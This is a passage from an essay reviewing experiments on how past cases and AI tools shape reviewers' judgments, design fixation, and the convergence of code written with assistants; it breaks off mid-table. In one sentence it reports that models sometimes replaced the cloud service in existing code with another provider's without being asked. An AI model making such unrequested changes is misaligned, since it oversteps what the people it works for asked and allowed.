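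Together with the sentencing experiment, this suggests that a list may influence people mostly through how often each outcome appears in it. The Chinese students' judgments shifted when they saw lists of mostly severe or mostly lenient sentences, while the skin raters, who saw every diagnosis equally often, did not become more accurate. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways. An experimenter could test it by showing one group of doctors the nearest images overall and another group the nearest images for each diagnosis.

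The team also tested the effect of computer errors by sometimes altering the probabilities shown to 155 raters so that they favoured a random incorrect diagnosis. The median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5% to a loss of 6.3%, and the altered probabilities misled experts as well as beginners. This part of the study used only probabilities, so it doesn't show how a set of misleading past images would affect raters.

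In a smaller experiment, doctors saw past cases but no prediction. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, asked 16 orthopaedists to look for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays each. Each doctor first gave an answer. The computer then showed her three past X-rays with known diagnoses: the two most similar ones that matched her answer and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. She then gave a final answer.

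The aim was to make doctors think instead of giving them a verdict. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Doctors changed their minds in only 16 of 288 decisions, 11 times for the better and 5 times for the worse. A fair coin tossed 16 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Cabitza and colleagues still call the effect positive, noting that errors fell from 61 to 55. They estimate that confirming an effect this small would take about 6,000 decisions.

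The experiment also had no comparison group, so some doctors might have corrected themselves just because they took a second look at the X-ray. Doctors may also have found it easier to stick with their first answer because they saw two matching cases and only one opposing case. If so, the experiment understates what a more even selection could do.

When doctors' confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. The residents found the past cases more useful than the specialists did, but none of the six residents became more accurate, while six of the ten specialists did. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is risky because a confident doctor is less likely to order another scan. For one X-ray with a fracture that is hard to see, the most similar past cases the computer found were correctly labelled but showed no fracture, so they could have reassured a doctor who had missed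 it.

### Judging before looking

Reviewers often see the computer's results before they have formed a view, as European patent examiners may with PreSearch. An obvious precaution is to have them write down their own judgment first.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with members of the public, who saw an AI's verdict but no past cases. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half saw the AI's rating before giving their own. The other half gave their own rating first, then saw the AI's and could confirm or change theirs. The AI's rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

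In that third case, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But the experiment did not show that judging first protected people from the AI's errors once they saw its rating. After seeing it, only 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the group that saw the AI's rating first, and the difference was not significant. A larger experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had the same result. With the AI's rating on the screen, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

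Few people switched fully to the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 who had judged first in the smaller experiment, 49 were right before they saw the AI's mistake. Afterwards, 32 were right, 10 gave the AI's answer, and the other 32 chose "medium", halfway between the AI's answer and the one the witness statements supported. This is roughly how people would respond if they averaged two opinions. On Collins's reasoning it is not foolish, since the AI had been right twice before, but it was a mistake here because the witness statements clearly supported one answer.

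Agudo and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a dish. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's wrong suggestion followed it less often and did better, although they still sometimes followed it. Judging first may help with some tasks, but it is not dependable. Agudo and colleagues still recommend it, with the AI giving a second opinion and another person settling any disagreement. Their data support involving another person more strongly than they support judging first.

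Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen but no past cases. The experts generally did better with the AI. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of a threshold for genetic testing moved to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

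Everyone in this experiment made an estimate alone before seeing the AI's, so the experiment can't show whether the order matters. The researchers report that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and they call this anchoring. But nearly equal weight is close to the 50% they describe as generally rational. The AI may also have had less influence than it appears. If an expert's first estimate was off and the AI's was accurate, looking at the image again after two weeks would tend to bring her closer to the AI's estimate even if she never saw it. A group that made both estimates without help would have shown how large this effect is.

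The evidence on timing thus comes mostly from predictions, and past cases may work differently. A reviewer can accept a prediction at a glance, but she has to read a precedent and can find reasons why it doesn't apply. If she has already made up her mind, she may read the precedent more critically, or look only for support for her view. The orthopaedists judged before they saw past cases and rarely changed their answers, but there was no comparison group that saw the cases first. An experimenter could settle whether timing matters with past cases by repeating the sentencing study and asking half the participants to write down the sentence they would give before they open the list.

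Recording a first judgment would have some value even if it did not improve the final one. If the café officer's file included her search results, as American patent files do, and a note of her view before searching, the council could later work out how far the precedents had shifted her view, and in which direction.

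## How seeing examples narrows what designers produce

A designer has to think of something new, while a reviewer judges something that already exists. Past designs can therefore also affect the designer by bringing some ideas to mind so easily that others never occur to her. Design fixation is the tendency to repeat features of an example one has seen, including its faults. Researchers studied it for decades before image generators existed, mostly by giving people a design problem and showing only some of them a picture of one solution.

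### A spill-proof cup with a straw

Jansson and Smith introduced the term in a 1991 paper. In one of their tasks, participants sketched ideas for a cheap, disposable coffee cup that would not spill. According to *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, a reconstruction of the brief in an online catalogue of design problems, the cup had to be durable and usable with one hand, and could not include a straw or a mouthpiece. Some participants got only the brief, while others also saw a drawing of an example cup with both a straw and a mouthpiece.

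People who had seen the drawing used its forbidden features more often than people who had not. The comparison matters because some people would have drawn a straw anyway, since it is an obvious way to drink from a closed cup. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, Jansson and Smith found the same pattern in four design problems, and experienced designers also copied the examples. Seeing the example changed what people drew, but both groups produced about the same number of designs.

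The copied straw is an inherited error that the designers could have avoided, since the written brief ruled it out. A hidden flaw that no brief mentions would presumably be even easier to copy. *Idea fixation in design* (2009) compares the effect to an older puzzle experiment, in which people solved a series of problems with one procedure, then kept trying it on a last problem where it did not work and overlooked a much easier solution.

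De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, explain fixation as a side effect of how memory works. An example makes its visible features easy to recall, and these crowd out alternatives the designer could have thought of herself. This would explain why telling people what to avoid helps so little, since a person trying not to draw a straw has to keep straws in mind. But not all reuse is fixation, because a firm may deliberately, and perhaps rightly, stay with a kind of solution it knows how to build.

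### When an example helps

The cup experiment used a bad example on purpose. *Fixation or inspiration* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) pooled 43 design studies to examine the effect of examples more generally. Compared with people who saw no examples, those who did produced more ideas related to the examples and covered fewer categories of ideas, but their ideas were more novel on average.

These results are compatible because variety and novelty measure different things. Suppose a designer who hasn't seen an example draws a cup with a screw lid, one with a valve and one with a sponge inside. Her ideas are varied, but many other people will have had the same three. Another designer, who has seen a cup sealed by a stretchy membrane, explores that single category more deeply and draws three kinds of membrane, one of which nobody else thinks of.

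Ideas that borrowed more from the examples also tended to be better. This is only a correlation, and it probably depends on most examples being reasonably good, since copying the straw made the cup meet its brief less well.

The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer examples and when the examples were less common. Sio and colleagues suggest that one uncommon example works best because the designer then explores unfamiliar ideas for long enough to find something. An ordinary similarity search instead returns several cases close to the problem, and it may show everyone the same few. That may suit a reviewer who wants to know what is usual, but it is a poor way to choose examples for someone who needs new ideas.

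An average over 43 studies can hide large differences between their results. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 similar experiments, found that the experimenters had varied 14 different things and that both methods and results differed greatly. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, proposed that some examples restrict ideas while others stimulate them. If so, it is more useful to ask which examples help designers than whether examples help overall.

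### Sketching a face for a chatbot

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) report an early test with AI-generated images. They asked 60 people with some experience of visual design, many of them students, to sketch as many different avatars as they could in 20 minutes for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example, a friendly robot. Twenty people had no further help, 20 could search Google Images and 20 could make pictures with Midjourney, an AI image generator. The experiment tested whether more images would help people sketch avatars less like the robot.

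Two raters who did not know the aims of the study checked each sketch for 14 features of the robot. The share of these features that a sketch repeated was its fixation score. Raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups of similar ideas. A participant's variety score depended on how many groups her sketches fell into. The originality of a sketch was

originality = 1 − (other participants with a sketch in the same group) / (all other participants)

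If 6 of the other 59 participants also drew a cat, for example, a cat scores 1 − 6/59, or about 0.90.

The team's statistical model implies that a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the robot's features when people had no image tool, 33% when they used Google Images and 35% when they used Midjourney. Both tools therefore seem to have led people to repeat more of the robot's features. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues conclude that Midjourney did so more than Google, but the gap between the tools is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The Google result is more relevant to archives because those participants were looking at retrieved pictures.

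People with either tool also tended to explore fewer kinds of ideas, though this evidence is weaker. For Google, the difference disappeared once the team accounted for people making fewer sketches, partly because searching took up drawing time. For Midjourney, a small and uncertain difference remained. Originality fell by about 0.03 with Midjourney and 0.01 with Google, which the team calls negligible.

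Much of the sameness came from the participants' own prompts. Two-thirds of the 117 prompts they typed into Midjourney contained words from the brief or words related to robots. Of the 468 images Midjourney returned, 44% showed humanoid robots much like the example. Sketches also tended to share more features with the example robot when the images just before them did. This doesn't prove the images caused the copying, because someone set on drawing a robot will both ask for robots and draw one. But one participant said he would "just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit".

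Some participants avoided copying the robot but copied something else instead. One typed "goddess" and drew three women's faces, all close to the pictures Midjourney had made. Her fixation score was low because a woman's face shares few features with the robot. The team calls this fixation displacement, which its main measure cannot detect. An archive could have the same effect. An architect who searches for alternatives to the terrace next door may copy the first one the software shows her, and her design would look original when compared with the terrace.

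### Experiments that point the other way

Xia, Qi and Jin (2026), in *GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education*, compared the same kinds of help and got a different result. They gave 45 industrial design students 160 minutes to design a wooden toy that would give older adults mental exercise. Fifteen students had no tool, 15 searched for images on Pinterest and 15 generated them with Midjourney. Ten experts then rated the designs without knowing which group they came from.

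The Midjourney and Pinterest groups both scored higher for originality and effectiveness than the group without a tool. The Midjourney designs were the most original but the least usable and feasible. The Pinterest designs scored highest on usability and feasibility, which the researchers attributed to students basing their ideas on real products. The Pinterest group also borrowed more literally, and some of its designs came close to imitation. Students complained that the search returned clusters of similar pictures.

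The results of the two experiments can be reconciled. Xia and colleagues did not give all the students the same starting example, and those without a tool mostly drew toys like those already in the shops. Their memories of ordinary toys had served as examples, so new pictures could easily improve on them. The experts also judged one developed design per student, while the avatar study counted many quick sketches. The Midjourney students tried few prompts and relied heavily on single images, yet produced the most original toys. This fits Sio and colleagues' finding that people can explore a narrower range of ideas and still produce more unusual ones.

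*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports a laboratory experiment in graphic design that separated coming up with ideas from carrying them out. At the idea stage, generative AI made the work of both design students and other students more creative. At the execution stage, it still helped the other students, who were novices, but design students who used it took 57% longer than those who didn't and did no better. A field experiment with professionals and a newer AI tool gave similar results. The paper attributes the gain at the idea stage to less fixation. But its measure of creativity combines novelty, relevance and complexity, so a designer could score well while staying close to a generated image.

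Other results fall in between. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that brief use of generative AI did not broadly change how novice designers think, although participants who were new to such tools generated more varied ideas than experienced users. In an experiment by Bordas and colleagues, ChatGPT helped people come up with more ways to protect an egg dropped from ten metres, but they still concentrated on a few kinds of solution. On balance, there is better evidence that people copy what is on the screen than that AI images generally make designers less original. The second claim does not hold up, and whether copying hurts depends on what people would have drawn otherwise.

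### One designer repeating herself and many designers alike

These experiments all concern what individuals produce, which is a separate matter from whether a town's terraces all come to look the same. *One Tool, One Taste* (2026), a study of websites that people build with AI, treats diversity as a property of a whole population, measurable as the number of effectively distinct types in it.

Suppose two towns each have four architects, and each architect sketches two terraces. In the first town, each architect finds a different past case and uses it for both sketches. In the second, all four see the same two cases and use each one once. Each architect in the second town produces more varied work, but the town gets only two designs, while the first gets four.

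| | Architect 1 | Architect 2 | Architect 3 | Architect 4 | Types per architect | Types in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | awning, awning | planters, planters | deck, deck | pergola, pergola | 1 | 4 |
| Second town | awning, planters | awning, planters | awning, planters | awning, planters | 2 | 2 |

The first town gets four kinds of terrace and the second gets only two, even though every architect in the first is fixated and each architect in the second has more varied ideas. A manager who checked each architect's work separately would prefer the second town and miss the homogenization.

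Most of the evidence on groups comes from generated ideas, often in the form of text. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges rated people's ideas as more creative when they used ChatGPT for tasks such as designing a toy. A later analysis of the same data found that only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas in the toy task were unique, compared with 100% of those that people had thought of alone. The review presents this as the extreme case, and such percentages depend heavily on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. Still, reduced variety is a common finding. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that AI assistance improved individual work and reduced effort, but variety across users declined as more of them adopted it.

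These results provide little evidence about retrieval, since De Freitas and colleagues attribute the similarity to the training that all sessions with a language model share. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, go further and argue that the models themselves have a form of design fixation. They collected 96 office chair designs that ten novice designers had made with ChatGPT and Midjourney, and compared them with 105 chairs from the Red Dot design contest. Any shortfall in originality could also come from the designers' inexperience, since the contest entries came from people who thought they might win.

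Online design contests come closer to a search of past cases, because entrants can look at real designs by other people. De Freitas and colleagues summarize several studies that compared open contests, where designers see the leading entries, with blind ones, where they don't. Open contests produced better designs on average but much less original ones. The meta-analysis found higher novelty, and one likely reason for the difference is that everyone in an open contest sees the same leading entries, as in the second town. Those entries are also common examples rather than uncommon ones.

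Designers copied visible features whether the example was a hand-drawn cup, a picture from Google or Pinterest, or an image from Midjourney. A group's designs converge only if its members share a source, which can be a model, a leaderboard or an archive. Unlike generated images, retrieved designs may have been built and used, which could explain why the Pinterest toys were more practical. None of these experiments used a tool that ranks an organization's own past cases by embeddings, so the size of such a tool's effect on variety is unknown.

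### Changing which examples people see, and when

The simplest remedy is a warning. Jansson and Smith found that telling people to avoid an example's faulty features did not reduce fixation, and later experiments with warnings have had mixed results. Teaching may work better. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, gave 12 teams of master's students three of the original design problems and found that teams copied less after learning what fixation is. Viswanathan found in a doctoral dissertation that building physical models can help designers drop the faults of a flawed example, though this depended on their experience. Building a model tests whether the design works, which is also the purpose of the revise step in case-based reasoning. But the more time designers spent building their first ideas, the more they stuck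 to variations on them.

Other remedies change the example. In research that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) cite, people fixated less on rough, abstract or unfinished pictures than on polished ones. A rough picture shows the general idea but leaves the designer to work out the details. *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) combines rough pictures with distant examples. For a chair on the theme of fluidity, the tool suggests analogies such as silk, a river or a waterfall. It then generates a design and puts a faint outline of it under the designer's canvas, like a drawing under tracing paper.

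Twelve people, half of them professional designers, used both Inkspire and an ordinary sketch-to-image tool. They rated Inkspire 5.8 out of 7 for exploring ideas and the other tool 3.8. Their prompts also varied more with Inkspire, but it had supplied many of the words, so this partly shows that people accepted its suggestions. They did not rate their final designs significantly higher with Inkspire. Because Inkspire changed both the analogies and the form of the images, the study doesn't show which change helped.

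In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) used expert ratings instead of self-ratings, but studied only nine design students. The students drew mascots with an AI tool, either by typing prompts or by making sketches that the tool turned into rough pencil drawings. Sketching tended to lead to more ideas, but the results for variety, originality and quality were inconclusive. Most students preferred to type, so it may be hard to get people to use a tool that deliberately slows them down, even if it works.

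De Freitas and colleagues describe another method, in which designers in a contest see AI-made variants of the leading entries instead of the originals. Each variant keeps the composition or central motif but changes the surface details, so designers can learn why an entry works but can't copy its exact look. This would be riskier for a building or a machine. The software would have to identify which features are only surface details, and a variant of a safe ramp may not be safe. The variant has also never been built, so the original's record of success doesn't apply to it.

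Using several assistants may keep a group's work more varied. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write two short essays with no AI, with one assistant, or with two. The single assistant was ChatGPT or Claude. People with two assistants used both, each in a different role. For a persuasive essay, one raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence. The team extracted the main points from the essays of 247 people and measured how similar those points were across writers.

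The average cosine similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none, while two assistants made no detectable difference. Both arrangements improved the essays by similar amounts. But the direct comparison of one assistant with two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), and the difference was only about 0.01. More people also felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants. It isn't clear whether the second model or the division of roles mattered. For an archive, the nearest equivalent would be searching two different kinds of collection, such as a council's own files and a foreign city's, but these results can't predict how well that would work.

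The order of work may matter more than the number of assistants. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote creative metaphors. Variety across the group fell when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people had their own ideas first and AI only refined them. A design tool could likewise open the archive only after the designer has saved a first sketch. Designers might not welcome this, because the AI's ideas usually raised a writer's individual ratings in the experiment. Each person therefore had a reason to ask for them, even though the group's work became more alike.

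## Whether AI assistance makes software more alike

The metaphor experiment separated having ideas from refining them. In finished software, researchers can similarly separate how a program is written from the methods it uses. Two large studies from 2026 did this, and both complicate the common claim that AI assistants are making all code the same.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 Python programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Kaggle is a website where entrants compete to make the most accurate predictions from the same data. Because everyone in a contest works on the same problem, changes in what people build are unlikely to fully explain a rise in similarity within contests.

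### Measuring wording and method

Suppose three entrants in a contest to predict house prices each write one line of code.

| Entrant | Code | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A | `price_model = RandomForest(train_data)` | random forest |
| B | `price_model = LinearRegression(train_data)` | linear regression |
| C | `m = RandomForest(X)` | random forest |

A looks almost the same as B but predicts prices in a different way. It uses the same method as C, which looks different. A measure of wording should place A near B, and a measure of method should place A near C.

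For wording, Burtch used TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It represents a program by the words and pairs of neighbouring words in it, and gives rare ones more weight. In its simplest form, the weight of a word is

weight = (number of times the program uses the word) × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of programs and n is how many of them contain the word. Among 1,000 programs, a word that appears in 900 gets a weight of about 0.1 per use, and a word that appears in 20 gets about 3.9. Two programs that share an unusual variable name therefore come out as much more alike than two that share only the word "import".

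To compare methods, Burtch used embeddings from a model trained to find code that does a similar job. To check that this measure differs from TF-IDF, Burtch wrote 25 artificial programs, covering five methods in five naming styles, and measured distance as 1 minus cosine similarity. Programs with the same method but different names were on average 0.03 apart by embeddings and 0.75 apart by TF-IDF. Programs with different methods but the same names were 0.27 apart by embeddings and 0.10 apart by TF-IDF. Real programs differ in many more ways, so the two measures probably separate method from naming less cleanly in practice.

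Burtch then summarized each contest in two ways. One is the average distance between submissions. The other is the effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which the submissions differ:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction k. If entrants differ only in whether they use a random forest or linear regression, all the variation lies in one direction and the rank is 1. If they also differ just as much, and independently, in how they fill in missing prices, each direction has half the variation and the rank is 2. If the second difference accounts for only a tenth of the variation, the rank is about 1.4. The rank is a useful addition because the average distance can be large even when a contest contains only two kinds of program, if those two are very different.

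### Seed 42

Machine-learning programs make random choices, such as which data to set aside for testing. A programmer can set a seed, an arbitrary starting number that lets other people reproduce those choices. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among Kaggle submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 91.9% by May 2026.

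The share was already growing by 0.31 percentage points a month before the release. Burtch's text gives the later growth as 0.92 points a month, but according to the methods section that figure is the increase in the trend, so the full rate is about 1.23 points. The observed shares confirm the higher rate. From 42%, growth of 1.23 points a month would bring the share to about 94% by May 2026, close to the actual figure, while growth of 0.92 points would bring it to only 81%.

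The use of 42 rose similarly in machine-learning code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, to more than 70% in early 2026. To link the rise to AI more directly, Burtch trained a program to recognize comments that read like a language model's. Among each person's submissions, after adjusting for the contest, those with the most AI-like comments were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those with the least AI-like comments. This supports the idea that assistants spread the number, but it accounts for only part of a rise of about 50 points. The program misses people who use AI and delete its comments, and some entrants may have picked up 42 from other people's published code.

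### Wording converged, but methods changed little

Burtch removed comments and masked all seeds before comparing whole programs, so the spread of 42 does not affect the other results.

| Measure | Change per month before ChatGPT's release | Change per month after | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seeds that are 42 (points) | +0.31 | +1.23 | < 0.001 |
| Average distance, wording | 0.0000 | −0.0017 | 0.005 |
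| Average distance, method | +0.0005 | −0.0002 | 0.28 |
| Effective rank, wording | +0.05 | −0.11 | < 0.001 |
| Effective rank, method | −0.004 | +0.04 | 0.17 |

These trends imply that the average distance in wording fell from about 0.79 at the release to about 0.72 in May 2026, and that the effective rank fell from about 33 to 28. Neither measure of method changed significantly. The pattern was the same among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners does not explain it. Most of the convergence was among programs that were already conventional, while the most unusual programs stayed about as unusual.

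The finding about methods is less certain than the table suggests. For average distance, the 95% confidence interval for the change in trend runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006 a month. This includes the −0.0017 found for wording, so on that measure alone, methods could be converging as fast as wording. But with a second embedding model, the change was close to zero and the interval excluded −0.0017. The effective rank for methods also rose slightly, if anything. However, in contests where the share of submissions with AI-style comments was ten percentage points higher, the distance between methods was 0.009 smaller, about half the difference for wording. Overall, methods seem to have converged little, if at all.

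Burtch also left out forks, which are declared copies of someone else's submission, and undeclared near-copies. Excluding them makes sense in a study of AI's influence, but it removes the clearest cases of entrants building on earlier work. The share of forks was growing before ChatGPT and then levelled off, although the change in trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). Perhaps some entrants who would once have copied another entrant's submission as a starting point now ask an assistant for one. If so, AI has replaced some reuse of past cases instead of adding to it.

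Similarity may be harmful even in contests. Kaggle ranks entrants on one set of test data while a contest is open and on a hidden set at the end. Across 129 contests, those with more similar submissions tended to have larger drops in score on the hidden data, and severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform contests. Most of this pattern comes from differences between contests, not from changes over time, so it does not show that AI caused the drops.

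### Less repetition inside a project

Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, found what looks like the opposite. They studied 50 long-lived open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python, as they stood in 2021, 2024 and 2026. By 2026, all the projects showed traces of coding agents. The team split each project into functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one job, and compared each function with the 20 most similar ones their search found. They used two embedding models to compare what the functions do and a score called CodeBLEU* to compare their wording and structure.

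In Java, functions from 2024 and 2026 were significantly less alike than those from 2021 when measured with CodeBLEU* and one of the two embedding models. The other model showed no significant change. In Python, no measure changed significantly, though two of the CodeBLEU* comparisons came close to significance (p = 0.063). Marchezan and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the assumption that AI necessarily makes code more alike.

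But they compared functions only within each project, a limit they acknowledge, so their results provide little evidence on whether different projects are becoming alike. Each project could contain varied functions and still match the others, like the architects who all drew the same two terraces.

Similarity within a project can also fall for reasons unrelated to how much software varies across projects. In 2021, the doccano project had two nearly identical functions, one for deleting labels and one for deleting comments. If a programmer or an agent merged them into a single function, doccano would become less repetitive but no less like other projects.

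The method may also exaggerate the fall. The 2021 comparison covered all the functions a project had accumulated, about 20,000 on average, while the later ones covered only newly added functions, about 2,000. Larger pools tend to contain closer matches, just as a woman looking for the 20 people closest to her height will find closer matches in a crowd of 20,000 than in one of 2,000. Marchezan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It would produce the pattern they found in Java, where similarity dropped between 2021 and 2024 and then barely moved while the pools stayed about the same size. In Python, it could be hiding a rise. The study also had no comparison group of projects that didn't adopt agents.

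Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, compared different projects, but only by the names in their code. They analysed about 1.1 million GitHub projects in six programming languages, grouped by creation date. They described each project by 27 features, such as the average length of its names and how often it joins words with underscores, as in `max_length`. Recently created projects varied less in naming style than older ones, and in several languages the variation fell markedly around 2023 and 2024.

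In five of the six languages, however, projects still had more similar names if their owners were closer in the network of people who work on code together. Programmers may therefore be moving toward a common style while still picking up habits from their colleagues.

In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a related shift in Python code that accompanies scientific papers. The share of function names joined by underscores rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Language models tend to use this style, but Xu and colleagues note that some of the trends they found began before the models were in wide use. All of these studies are observational. Together they provide good evidence that the wording of code has become more alike across projects, but much weaker evidence that programmers now solve problems in the same way.

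### Choices that people leave to the assistant

Burtch attributes the difference to what people specify in their requests. A contestant may tell the assistant to use a random forest but not how to name variables or load the data. The assistant fills these gaps with the same usual choices for everyone, while the choices people make themselves stay varied.

Burtch's breakdown of the code fits this account. The names of variables, libraries and settings became more alike, as did the commands for loading, rearranging and plotting data. Commands that call a machine-learning algorithm did not become significantly more alike (p = 0.43).

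But Burtch did not see anyone's prompts, so had to guess which choices people had left open. Another possible explanation is that the algorithm affects a contest entrant's score and the variable names don't, so entrants have a reason to look for an unusual algorithm even if an assistant suggests every candidate. Burtch accepts that these incentives may have preserved variety, and expects more convergence in routine company work. A developer who only wants to fix a bug may leave the whole method to the assistant.

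Experiments that leave choices open support the first half of the explanation. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks without naming a library (a package of ready-made code) to use. To handle tables of data, the models used the established library pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. Asked 100 times each to start a web server project, they chose Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%.

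The team also reports that each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across 525 tasks, and treats this as a lack of diversity. This is weak evidence, because the reference solutions to the same tasks used only 34 libraries. The fact that all eight models used the same three libraries most often is stronger evidence.

To test the choice of programming language, the team described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react very fast. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety. When the team asked the models which language would be best, the top recommendation matched the language they mostly used in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Someone who asks for advice first and then specifies the recommended language would therefore often get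 a different program from someone who just asks for the code.

These models are old, but newer ones also have strong defaults. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran a coding agent on three Claude models and gave it 2,430 open-ended requests, such as to add a database. Within each type of project, the most frequently chosen tool was the same for all three models in 18 of 20 categories. Amplifying, the firm behind the study, ran the agent on the newer Claude Fable 5 for a follow-up, *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The agent chose GitHub Actions every time it picked a tool for automated testing and release, and Stripe every time it picked one for payments. Amplifying sells this kind of test to software vendors, so it has an interest in showing that an agent's choices matter.

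The follow-up also found a trend away from shared tools. Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of picking an existing tool in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for the oldest model tested. This could make projects less dependent on the same components. But Amplifying did not measure whether the code Fable 5 wrote for different projects is similar.

The second half of Burtch's explanation, that choices people specify stay varied, has less support. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which models sometimes replaced the cloud service in existing code with another provider's without being asked. People may also change what they ask for. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that models produced working code more reliably with popular frameworks than with less popular ones. A programmer who specifies an unusual framework and keeps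 getting broken code may switch to a common one, which would make the choices people specify less varied.

### What the existing code decides

In an established project, the existing code already determines many choices for the programmer and the assistant. A project that already uses one library for dates will probably keep using it. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked at 26,760 changes that coding agents proposed to real projects. The agents imported libraries in 29.5% of the changes but added a new one to the project's list of requirements in only 1.3%. The agents may have been cautious, but Twist and Zhang suggest that they may also struggle to install new packages.

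The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this with the narrow choices in the earlier experiment and suggest that the surrounding project encourages broader use. The two counts are hard to compare, since 1,832 real projects need more libraries than 525 short exercises. The study also did not compare the agents with human programmers on the same projects.

Amplifying's tests offer cleaner evidence because the requests stayed the same while the project changed. Fable 5's favourite tool differed between projects in 13 of 20 categories. In Ong and Vikati's earlier test, the agent always recommended Vercel for putting a JavaScript project online but usually chose Railway for a Python one. Some of this variation is unavoidable, since many tools work with only one language. Still, the tests show that a model with strong defaults can produce different results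 when it starts from different code. Following a project's own precedents could make each project more uniform while keeping projects different from one another.

AI may also lead individual programmers to try more unfamiliar libraries and new combinations of them. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in 80 million code contributions through the end of 2024. They compared the same programmers at times when they used AI more and less. Using AI for 30% of their code was associated with about 2.2% more libraries that were new to them and 3.5% more new combinations. They also found more combinations that nobody had used before, which they interpret as evidence against a loss of variety across programmers as a group. But a few programmers can produce new combinations while most settle on the same few libraries, and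 the researchers acknowledge that their study design is not ideal for establishing cause.

### How to isolate retrieval

Neither Burtch nor Marchezan and colleagues isolate the effect of retrieval. Both studies compare code from before and after AI assistants became common, so their results combine the effects of what the models learned in training, any past code the assistants looked up, and changes in how people work. Neither study records what an assistant read before writing a piece of code.

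Coding agents do not necessarily search an archive by similarity. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that none used retrieval-augmented generation over code. These agents search the current project for exact words and file names. They can still find and copy an earlier solution this way, but they will miss one that does the same job in different words.

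Xu and colleagues come closest to testing retrieval itself. They gave six models programming problems in two ways, either with only a description or with a correct human solution to analyse and revise. The average cosine similarity between a model's code and the human solution was 0.21 to 0.32 when the model saw only the description and 0.50 to 0.85 when it saw the solution, depending on the model and language. Every model's revised code was also closer to the human solution than to the code the same model had written from the description alone.

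A single precedent can therefore make a model's program very different from what it would otherwise write. But the researchers told the models to revise a precedent that solved exactly the same problem, whereas a search usually finds a case that only resembles the new one. They also measured how closely each program followed its precedent, not how similar different people's programs were to each other.

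A better experiment would have the same model do the same tasks for many simulated teams, varying only the code it can search for each team. Each task would have several good solutions.

| Condition | Code available to the model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
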